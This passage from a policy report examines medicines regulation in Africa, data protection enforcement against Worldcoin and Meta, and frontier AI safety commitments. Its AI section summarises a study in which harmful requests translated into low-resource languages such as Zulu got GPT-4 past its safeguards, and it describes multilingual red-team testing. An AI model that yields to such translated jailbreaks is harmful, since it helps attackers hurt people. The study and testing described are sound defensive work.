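The African Medicines Agency (AMA) extends this cooperation to the whole continent. The African Union adopted its treaty in February 2019, and the treaty took effect in November 2021 after 15 countries ratified it. The agency, based in Kigali, Rwanda, began full operations in October 2025. By late October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 member states had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest markets for medicines, had not committed to it when the agency launched.

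The AMA can organise joint reviews and factory inspections, give scientific opinions, help countries to test samples, and share warnings about bad medicines, but it can't license a medicine. The European Medicines Agency's reviews lead to a single licence that binds every member of the European Union, whereas an African government can disregard the AMA's opinion. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *The African Medicines Agency*, say that this respect for national sovereignty was critical to winning support for the treaty. Darko is the agency's director general. Because of this compromise, a company with a favourable AMA opinion must still apply country by country.

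A trial run before the agency opened gives some idea of what it can do. The organisers accepted 24 medicines from 64 expressions of interest and later dropped three for breaking the terms. By the end of October 2025 they had listed 12, rejected two and deferred seven. The listed medicines took 194 to 208 days, slightly less than the target of 210. That is quick for a new procedure, but the organisers had chosen the medicines, and the count ended at the continental listing. How quickly national regulators act on these listings will matter more to patients.

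In the last week of October 2026, the agency swore in seven technical committees, which cover:

- the evaluation of medicines and vaccines
- clinical trials
- market control
- laboratories
- safety monitoring
- inspections
- medical devices and new technologies

The next day the African Medicines Agency opened two hubs. According to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026), one will coordinate training for national regulators and the other will advise manufacturers early in a product's development. This advice is not binding.

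The plan for the AMA's first phase provided for 43 core staff and a staff budget of US$7.57 million for eight months of 2025, with another 150 staff by 2030. Malawi's regulator alone had 53 staff in 2021. The AMA therefore depends on experts lent by national regulators, such as the 78 assessors and 72 inspectors whom governments appointed for the trial run. It can spare ten countries from each reviewing the same dossier, but it adds few reviewers of its own.

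Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that the agency needs US$100 million for its first five years. The European Union and the Gates Foundation have promised €100 million over five years, which would cover that, but the agency will be at risk of a shortfall when the grants end. East Africa's scheme was supposed to stop depending on donors after five years, but nine years later it still had not.

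Pooling also does not remove the cost of building national regulators. Alfonso, N'Jambong and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation*, estimated that ten countries at maturity levels 1 and 2 would need about US$60 million to carry out their plans for reaching level 3. Two-thirds of that would go on equipment, buildings and recruitment, which each country needs at home. The region could fill some gaps together, in areas such as quality management and emergency planning, for an estimated US$3.3 million.

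### What can go wrong with borrowed judgement

A foreign regulator weighs a medicine's benefits and risks for its own population. Patients elsewhere may have different diseases, take different drugs alongside it, or keep it in a hot home without a refrigerator. The European Medicines Agency partly recognizes this by having a separate procedure for products meant for poorer countries. In more than two decades, the agency has given positive opinions on only 12 new products under that procedure, including a malaria vaccine.

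The objection is weaker for generics, which made up 95 per cent of ZaZiBoNa's applications up to 2019. Regulators mainly need to check whether the copy matches the original, and the answer seldom depends on the country. A reader commenting online on In Development's article went further, arguing that African countries should automatically accept any drug approved by the FDA or a similar agency, because biological differences between populations are usually small and delay also kills people.

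The history of the HIV drug tenofovir supports the concern about delay. The FDA approved it in 2001, but African treatment programmes only began switching to it around 2010. Many patients meanwhile took stavudine, a cheaper drug with disfiguring and sometimes fatal side effects. Faster reviews alone would not have been enough, because the manufacturer had registered tenofovir in only five sub-Saharan countries by early 2006, and its price was also a barrier at first. Automatic acceptance of another regulator's approval would remove the need for an application. But it would not make a company supply a small market, and the regulator might have no local firm to contact for a recall.

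Reliance also spreads delays and mistakes. If WHO takes 17 months to review a vaccine, every country that relies on its decision waits that long. If a joint review misses a fault, ten countries may license the same bad medicine. Ten separate reviews would give ten chances to catch the fault only if each country had enough staff to review the medicine properly, and the countries that most need reliance don't have them. ZaZiBoNa's second reviewer and WHO's quality check probably catch more mistakes than several hurried national reviews would. Countries can limit delays by accepting decisions from more than one source. In March 2025, WHO also proposed shortening its reviews of products that a listed authority had already approved.

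Reliance, like any review of a dossier, can miss a bad batch, as the syrup poisonings showed. The strongest practical argument for it is therefore that it frees staff to test shipments and inspect shops, which no foreign regulator will do for them. That benefit depends on the government letting the regulator keep its money and staff once reviews take less time.

Relying on other regulators' reviews could also leave a country without people who know how to do one, but joint review seems to have had the opposite effect. Some East African regulators had no assessors before their scheme began and later built up their own, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community*. All nine active members of ZaZiBoNa said that its training had improved their assessors' work. The ZaZiBoNa answers are the regulators' own opinions, but it is easy to verify that the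 East African regulators gained assessors.

The evidence covers regulators whose staff took part in the reviews, so it is of little use for judging how countries fare when they simply accept a foreign report. Training also conflicts with speed. Sithole and colleagues found that some countries sent inexperienced assessors to ZaZiBoNa, and recommended training them separately so that only competent assessors do the reviews. This would probably make the reviews better and faster, but newcomers would lose some of the practice that has been the scheme's clearest success.

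## Copying a foreign law: data protection

A country that copies a foreign law must still find people to apply it, unlike one that relies on a foreign regulator's decisions. Data protection laws, which govern how organisations collect, use and share information about people, are among the most widely copied technology rules. Most of the recent ones follow the European Union's.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires an organisation to have a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract, before using someone's data, and to assess risky projects in advance. People can ask an organisation to show, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Every member state has an independent authority that investigates complaints and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These authorities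 are funded to do this work. Ireland's, which supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin, had a budget of about €28 million in 2024.

### How the European rules spread

The strongest legal pressure comes from Europe's limits on sending data abroad. Since the 1990s, European companies have been able to send personal data freely only to countries whose protection the European Commission considers "adequate". For other countries, they usually have to write safeguards into a contract with the recipient, which takes time and adds legal fees. A call centre in Nairobi therefore has a commercial reason to want a European-style law at home. According to CEPA, a Washington research group that maps the spread of the GDPR, many governments copy it because they share Europe's concerns and want to keep data flowing with Europe.

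Several African governments have asked the European Commission for an adequacy decision, but none has received one, according to the French law firm Gide. Argentina has had one since 2003 and Uruguay since 2012, and the Commission published a draft decision for Brazil in September 2025. The GDPR requires the Commission to check whether a country has an effective independent authority, so passing a law is not enough.

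Other influences reward countries for having a law. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and five African states joined it between 2016 and 2019. West African governments agreed a common text in 2010. Southern African governments received a model law in 2013 from a project that the UN's telecommunications agency ran with European money, though Gide reports little follow-up. French-speaking regulators have had their own association since 2007, which helps to explain why Data Protection Africa's *Mapping the progress (and delays) for data protection in Africa* found that 75 per cent of traditionally French-speaking countries had a law and that many were among the earliest to adopt one. The World Bank also made a data protection law a condition for part of its loan for Nigeria's digital identity system. A treaty body or a lender can easily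 confirm that a law exists, but needs much more effort to find out whether anyone enforces it.

### Counting laws and regulators

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed one, and since 2020 the average has been 5.4. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count only 144 for about the same time, probably because they include only comprehensive laws already in force. Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi have passed laws since Greenleaf's count, according to Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*, so the total by Greenleaf's method is now at least 175.

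*Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists 44 African countries with a data protection law and 37 with a working authority as of April 2026. A company report summarised in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) counts 45 and 39. On either count, more than four-fifths of the African countries with a law also have an authority to enforce it.

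The gap may be larger than it looks, because we know only that the authorities counted as "working" have opened their offices. The data on telephone regulators have the same weakness. IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation* reports that the campaign group Access Now found that the two main obstacles across the continent were wide exemptions in the laws and authorities that lack independence.

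### Form without function

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term isomorphic mimicry for adopting the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere in a way that hides the lack of function. The idea comes from biology, where a harmless species may survive by resembling a poisonous one, and it reached development policy through the sociology of organisations. It became an accusation only in development policy, as Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012) observes.

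Pritchett and colleagues give the example of a modern courthouse in the Solomon Islands, which a foreign aid mission helped build for millions of dollars. Officials used it twice in its first year, although the country had a backlog of 800 cases. Mozambique adopted excellent budget laws and software, and scored an average of B on measures of formal change but C on measures of practice. Officials there complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

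In their account, mimicry lasts because an organisation can win support more quickly by resembling an admired foreign model than by achieving results. Donors then reward the resemblance and give the new body more work than it can handle, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. Data protection fits this description well. A GDPR-style law covers every school, clinic, bank and shop in the country from the day it takes effect, and a new authority may have a few dozen staff to supervise them all.

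They also estimated that the fifteen weakest states would take 672 years to match Singapore's administrative ability at their average pace since independence. This is a poor forecast because it extends a straight line from rough, subjective scores, and African medicines regulators have improved much faster. But it illustrates that time alone does not build an institution.

At any one moment, a regulator that is slowly being built is hard to tell from one that exists for show, because both have a statute, a logo and few decisions. Over time, the signs of a genuine regulator are a growing budget and cases against tougher opponents, including government departments. It can point to people it has helped, not only to workshops and memberships. Its government amends the law when a case exposes a fault. The best single sign is a decision that stands after a powerful opponent fights it.

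### From statute to sanction

Cape Verde, a country of about half a million people, passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, but the members of its data protection authority took office only in 2015. For fourteen years the law had no regulator in place to enforce it. Ghana set up an office more quickly after its 2012 Act, but the commission spent its early years mainly getting organisations to register. The maximum fine for failing to register was 250 penalty units, or 3,000 cedis (a few hundred dollars).

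Kenya appointed its first Data Commissioner a year after passing its 2019 data protection act. In September 2023 the commissioner fined a digital lender, a nightclub and a school a total of about 9.4 million shillings (US$64,000). The lender had misused contact details, while the nightclub and the school had published people's photographs without proper consent. A much larger company would not have paid much more, because Kenya caps fines at 5 million shillings (about US$39,000) or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. The European rule uses the higher of its two figures. Kenya's change removed most of the threat to multinationals.

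Brazil's law dates from 2018, and its data protection authority began work in late 2020. The authority issued its first fine in July 2023, charging a small telemarketing firm 14,400 reais (about US$3,000). Within a year it was confronting Meta, though at the time of the first fine it might have seemed a clear case of mimicry.

India has taken longer than its resources would suggest. Its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which lets the government exempt its own agencies, in August 2023. The Act could not operate without rules, which the government issued only in November 2025. The rules set up the enforcement board at once but give companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. Some delay is normal, since the EU also gave companies two years to prepare for the GDPR. But a government with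 India's supply of lawyers and officials did not need 27 months to write the rules, so politics probably explains more of the wait than thin capacity does.

In the meantime, India's competition authority took on some of the work of protecting data. In November 2024 it fined Meta about 213 crore rupees (US$25 million) over a 2021 WhatsApp privacy policy that made users accept data sharing with Facebook. An appeal tribunal later issued its own directions, and in February 2026 Meta and WhatsApp asked the Supreme Court to suspend those directions (Supreme Court of India, 2026).

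Figures for fines, complaints and registrations can mislead. Few complaints may mean that companies behave well, or that few people have heard of the authority. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa* reports that most of the organisations filing with African regulators are multinationals, and that some smaller firms think compliance would cost more than the penalty. Registers therefore fill up with companies that already follow the GDPR. Fines are a better measure of a regulator's effort, but newspapers report the amount announced and often miss the amount paid, which in Nigeria was very different.

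### Kenya and the iris scans

Worldcoin is a digital identity and cryptocurrency project run by Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Its operators scan people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to verify that each user is a unique person. In Kenya in 2023, they offered each person cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings (US$50). Thousands queued at a Nairobi conference centre. More than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up before the government stopped the scanning that August.

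As early as June 2022, Kenya's Data Commissioner told the companies to restrict their processing until they gave a lawful basis for it or 60 days had passed. They replied that they would carry on, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In September 2023 the commissioner cancelled their registration and, as CIPIT recounts, found them liable for breaching the right to privacy. The commissioner also went to court for orders to secure the data, which the companies opposed (Kenya Law, 2024). Prosecutors closed the criminal case, and in June 2024 the company announced that it would come back, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

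Five organisations, led by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, had meanwhile sued in August 2023. The companies argued that the groups should have complained to the commissioner first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected this because the Act lets only "data subjects", the people whose data is at stake, complain to the commissioner, so the organisations had no such route to exhaust. Kenya's 2010 constitution also lets anyone sue over a violation of rights. The companies objected, very late, that nobody had served the papers on them abroad. The judge answered that their agents had worked in Kenya and their Nairobi lawyers had argued the case without protest.

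On 5 May 2025 the judge found the scanning unlawful. The companies had not made a proper risk assessment. They had also failed to obtain valid consent, because operators had sometimes accepted the terms for users and the payment had put pressure on poor people. The judgment discusses decisions of the European Court of Justice, including one on what counts as proof of consent. Copying the wording of a law can thus give judges foreign case law to consult, which is useful when they have few precedents of their own.

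The court ordered the companies to erase the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner's office later confirmed the deletion, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. The companies paid no fine, and each side bore its own costs. The commissioner has limited means of proving that no copy survives on a foreign server. Even so, this is the clearest success in the African record. It needed both the regulator, which investigated, halted the scanning and supervised the deletion, and the campaigners, who obtained the binding court order.

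### Nigeria's two fines against Meta

Two Nigerian agencies investigated a much larger company, Meta, over the same change in WhatsApp's privacy policy that later led to the Indian fine. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began the inquiry in May 2021, and the data protection authority also took part. ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024) explains that the commission treated the misuse of data as a competition and consumer problem, which brought it within the commission's powers. Meta proposed remedies in April 2024, but the commission thought them inadequate and fined the company US$220 million that July, 38 months after the inquiry began.

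A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 (FCCPC, 2025). Meta also had to stop sharing Nigerians' WhatsApp data with Facebook without their explicit consent, publish a new data policy, and pay US$35,000 towards the cost of the investigation, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*. It had 60 days to pay the fine. In September 2026 it was still negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

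The specialist regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, did worse. Created by a 2023 Act, it investigated Meta's advertising for 17 months and in February 2025 demanded US$32.8 million. It also ordered Meta to get specific consent for targeted advertising, to stop sending data abroad without approval, and to stop collecting information about people who do not use its services. Meta sued, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing, and threatened to close its services in Nigeria. The two sides settled in October 2025.

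PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* gives that sum as the settlement amount, but the terms it quotes set aside the orders that contained the fine. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a report by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times based on certified court papers, confirms that Meta paid only the commission's legal fees. In place of the detailed orders, Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve and to follow its existing obligations under the Act. The commission kept its general powers but gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters.

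Meta also agreed to support two years of public data protection work. According to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026), the programme includes awareness campaigns and training for data protection officers. Nigeria may well need these, but a regulator that depends on a company for its training programme has a reason to avoid conflict with it. The programme is also expected to cover research on cross-border transfers, one of the issues in dispute.

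The commission's spokesman defended the deal as a way to correct behaviour without harming business. The commission may also have agreed to it because its original orders were weak. In June 2026 a federal court threw out a penalty of 60 billion naira, tens of millions of dollars, that Nigeria's advertising regulator had sought from Facebook's local company. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. An agency needs lawyers and careful procedure to defend a large fine in court, and may have to give one up if it doubts that its orders were properly prepared.

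In January 2026 a legal rights group and five users did what the commission had agreed not to do and sued Meta in the Lagos High Court over targeted advertising. Meta replied that its terms of service were a contract that made the profiling necessary, an argument that European regulators had rejected in 2023. The Lagos judge rejected it too on 25 September (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The judge ordered Meta to stop using the applicants' data unlawfully and to swear by 20 November that its Nigerian operations complied with the Act. The case took 254 days. The judge awarded the applicants US$100,000 of the US$200 million they had claimed. The award is trivial for Meta, which can appeal.

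### Brazil's order on AI training

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train generative AI models on people's public posts and photographs. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, complained. On 2 July the national data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy immediately or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) for each day it did not comply. The authority said Meta had given users too little information, made it hard to refuse and taken no special care with children's data. Meta had paused similar plans in Europe a few weeks earlier at the Irish regulator's request.

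Meta complied and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simple opt-out form, and exclude under-18s' accounts until the authority decided otherwise. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October.

The order therefore delayed the training by about two months but did not prevent it. Meta continued on an opt-out basis, which is much weaker than asking for consent because most users ignore such notices. But Brazilians got an easier refusal form than Meta had planned, and the exclusion of children was a real concession. The authority obtained this through a daily fine, without a court case. The fine was too small to worry Meta, which cared more about launching its products in a country with over 100 million Facebook users.

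### Why these cases had an effect

Market size helped Brazil and Nigeria. Meta threatened to leave Nigeria, where it had over 60 million users, but it stayed and negotiated. Cape Verde has only half a million people, and a company might find it cheaper to close its service there than to change it. African countries have had a common data protection treaty in force since 2023, but they have no shared authority to enforce it, whereas the African Medicines Agency lets them share reviews of medicines. A large market is also not enough by itself, because India has far more users than Brazil and its data protection board had no duties to enforce against Meta.

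A local presence mattered more in Kenya. Tools for Humanity had to scan irises in person, so it needed equipment, agents and crowds in Nairobi, where officials could find them. Other African regulators have also done best against companies within their reach. WeeTracker mentions Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data law, which sent a digital lender's director to prison in July 2025, and a fine of about US$500,000 that Nigeria's data commission imposed on MultiChoice, a South African television company with a large Nigerian business.

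Organised groups brought complaints in all three countries. Courts in Kenya and Nigeria were willing to hear them, and both countries' rules allow groups to sue in the public interest. A copied law gives people much less protection where only an injured individual may sue and must pay a lawyer to do so.

The kind of order also made a difference. Deleting a database or suspending a policy is a single act, and outsiders can see fairly quickly whether a company has tried to do it. Nigeria asked Meta to change its everyday handling of data, which only someone with access to its systems could check. Tracy Keshi, of a Nigerian journalism centre, told Premium Times that without independent audits nobody could tell whether Meta had really changed how it handled data. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, added that the privacy controls Nigerians now see come from a global system shaped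 by stricter places such as Europe. European regulators in that sense substitute for Nigeria's, but only for the features Meta chooses to offer everywhere.

All this evidence comes from disputes big enough to reach the news. Nobody knows how many ordinary companies in Kenya or Nigeria handle data more carefully because of the law, and that effect could easily matter more than one dispute with Meta.

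### Whether to pass the law early

The best argument for passing a law before anyone can enforce it is that judges can apply it. In October 2021, when Kenya's data protection commissioner had been in office for less than a year, the High Court ruled under the 2019 Act that the government had acted illegally by introducing a national identity card without a data protection assessment. A new regulator would have found it hard to stop a ministry's flagship project. The constitution alone might have supported a general ruling on privacy, but it does not require such an assessment. The judge in the Lagos case also relied on legislation, making five declarations under the 2023 Act and one under the constitution.

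This defence depends on working courts and on groups with the money to use them. It is strongest in Kenya, Nigeria and India, where the law would have had some effect anyway. It does not help explain what Cape Verdeans gained from their law before 2015.

Critics answer that a law without enforcement misleads people. Someone may hand over a fingerprint or a medical record believing that an official is checking what happens to it, and a government may cite its statute when it builds a large identity database. The second danger is better documented. Access Now criticised a 2020 amendment in Kenya that widened the security services' access to personal data, a year after the country had passed its data protection law. The first danger may be smaller than it sounds, because few people seem to know about these laws, though that also means few will sue under them. Israel Boboye, a colleague of Keshi's,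 said that many Nigerian users and organisations still did not understand basic standards.

A narrower law would partly answer both objections. Legislators could create the right to sue at once but, until the authority has grown, require registration and other paperwork only for large companies and government databases. They could also leave the largest cases to a consumer or competition agency that already has heavier penalties, as happened in India and Nigeria. Governments do sometimes revise their first laws. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. Botswana replaced its 2018 Act with one that took effect in January 2025, and Algeria amended its law that July to make organisations appoint data protection officers. Kenya has not yet changed its rule capping fines at the lower figure.

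## What frontier AI safety commitments need from governments

Judges in Kenya and Nigeria could apply data protection law, but few countries have any law on the most severe risks of AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The rest rely on frontier AI safety commitments, public promises by the developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, set limits and hold back models they cannot make safe enough. A developer usually sets out the details in a safety framework, a document stating which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

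### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to check how close its models are to it. Each company also commits not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep it below that point. The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More companies had joined by then, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

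The Seoul text gives a special role to "home governments", which it defines as the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered. They may help set thresholds and evaluate models, and may receive information too sensitive to publish. Nine of the original sixteen companies are American, and the others are from Canada, France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments therefore gave this role to six governments, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

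India hosted the first of these summits in the Global South in February 2026, where participants made a different kind of promise. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Indian developers among the participants, who promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. An Indian ministry's description, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), allows "flexibility" in the choice of evaluation methods.

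Neither New Delhi commitment includes a threshold or a promise to hold anything back. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. The Seoul promises still stand, though, and the New Delhi ones cover whether a model behaves properly in Telugu or Swahili, which the Seoul promises did not cover.

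The safety frameworks have changed a good deal since Seoul. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still describes as voluntary, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise that, whatever its competitors did, Anthropic would stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its own rules in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to their critical threshold for cyberattacks. When a company revises a limit as its model approaches it, outsiders can seldom tell whether the company has learned something about the risk or wants the limit out of the way.

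The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks had become more complete but still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

Signing the Seoul commitments has not always led to a safety framework. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen original signatories. Nine months after the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers and listed frameworks for five of them, but none for Z.ai. No one had the power to penalise the company for lacking one.

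### The laws that give some promises force

Two laws now make parts of these promises enforceable. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. A code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that follow it can cite this as evidence that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) explains that signatories must set measurable risk thresholds and base each decision to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

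California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. The law lets each company set its own limits and punishes it for breaking or misdescribing them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public that November, so a $1 million fine would matter mainly for the publicity and the court case.

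Neither law has a government routinely approve each model before release, as a medicines regulator does for drugs. Several proposals in November 2026 would go further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Newsom was also planning an order to let state agencies prepare for new rules before legislators pass them, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

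In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that to change after the Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist.

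Even the United States would have to build most of the regulatory capacity these proposals assume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a plan OpenAI published in mid-2026 was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. By the definition used for medicines and telephones, the American government has thin regulatory capacity for judging frontier models, though its courts do have jurisdiction over the companies.

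### Risk thresholds

Companies' safety thresholds are public promises that outsiders find hard to check. For example, a company's framework commits it to adding safeguards once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, but the test results that show whether a model can do this belong to the company. The European Commission's AI Office can demand to see them, and California receives summaries of some risk assessments. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but more than two years later companies still write their own.

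The European Commission and California's attorney general can punish some breaches, but the laws they enforce treat harm elsewhere differently. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the European market. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, anywhere in the world. A disaster in Lagos would therefore count under California's law, but only the attorney general could bring a case, and would have little political reason to spend money on it.

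A damage threshold set for one economy can be too high for another. California's threshold of a billion dollars is a small part of its own economy but roughly two-fifths of The Gambia's annual output. A cyberattack that closed every Gambian bank for a week could be a national emergency and still fall well below that threshold. Companies' own thresholds usually describe what a model can do rather than how much damage it causes, which avoids part of the problem. But a company that asks whether a model could break into well-defended systems may learn little about whether a much weaker model could break into poorly defended ones.

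### Outside testing

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test some models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so the developer decides what access to give. The EU code expects developers to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called on governments to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money.

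Without outside testing, companies assess their own work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as effectively as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company judged the goal complete in October, nearly three months early, and removed it from the list. The result may well be sound, but the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

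Countries with thin regulatory capacity have little part in this. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the international network of AI safety institutes has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. It also reports that the institutes have average budgets of about $10 million and no mandate to monitor systems already in use. Each institute answers to its own government. But if an evaluator in London finds that a model will help make nerve gas, and the developer fixes the model for everyone, people in Nairobi are protected too. Europe's privacy rules similarly gave Nigerians controls that Meta had built for markets with stricter rules.

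### Languages that the tests leave out

That protection depends on the model behaving the same way in Nairobi. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong, Menghini and Bach, is the best-known evidence that it might not. They used a free online tool to translate 520 harmful requests into languages with little text for AI training, including Zulu, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1 per cent in English. The combined figure is the relevant one because an attacker can try several languages in turn, but it overstates the weakness in any single language.

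GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have known about the problem since that study. In a 2025 test led by Singapore, the safety institutes' network gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. AI graders also disagreed with human reviewers, so a company that relies on automatic grading in Kiswahili could miss failures.

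Both models in that exercise had open weights, which anyone could download, and neither was among the strongest of its time. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which handle many more languages well. But greater fluency doesn't guarantee safety, since a model that writes Hausa well can also write convincing scams in it. Regular, published testing in these languages is missing. In 2025, Yong and a different group of colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention.

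Existing tests may measure the wrong things. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey showing that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate English tests instead of writing new ones. A translated health test may, for instance, include little about tuberculosis, which is common in India but rare in the countries where most test writers live. Bhatia and colleagues add that companies choose which researchers get special access.

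The New Delhi commitment on multilingual testing is the first to address this gap, and nobody can enforce it. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through the Hiroshima process, a reporting scheme that the G7 countries started. Such reports can show that a company tested a model in Bengali, but a Bengali speaker has to read the questions and answers to judge whether the test was any good. Host states such as Bangladesh have millions of people who could do that, and the work doesn't require a secure laboratory.

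Weak safeguards in one language also put people elsewhere at risk, because someone in London can easily translate a request into Zulu. Home states therefore have a reason to pay for testing safeguards in languages such as Zulu, since it protects their own residents too.

### Incident reporting

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed only to "work toward" sharing information, so the firmer duties come from law. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines for reports to the AI Office that range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Officials will rarely discover an unreported incident unless an employee tells them, and California's law protects employees who do.

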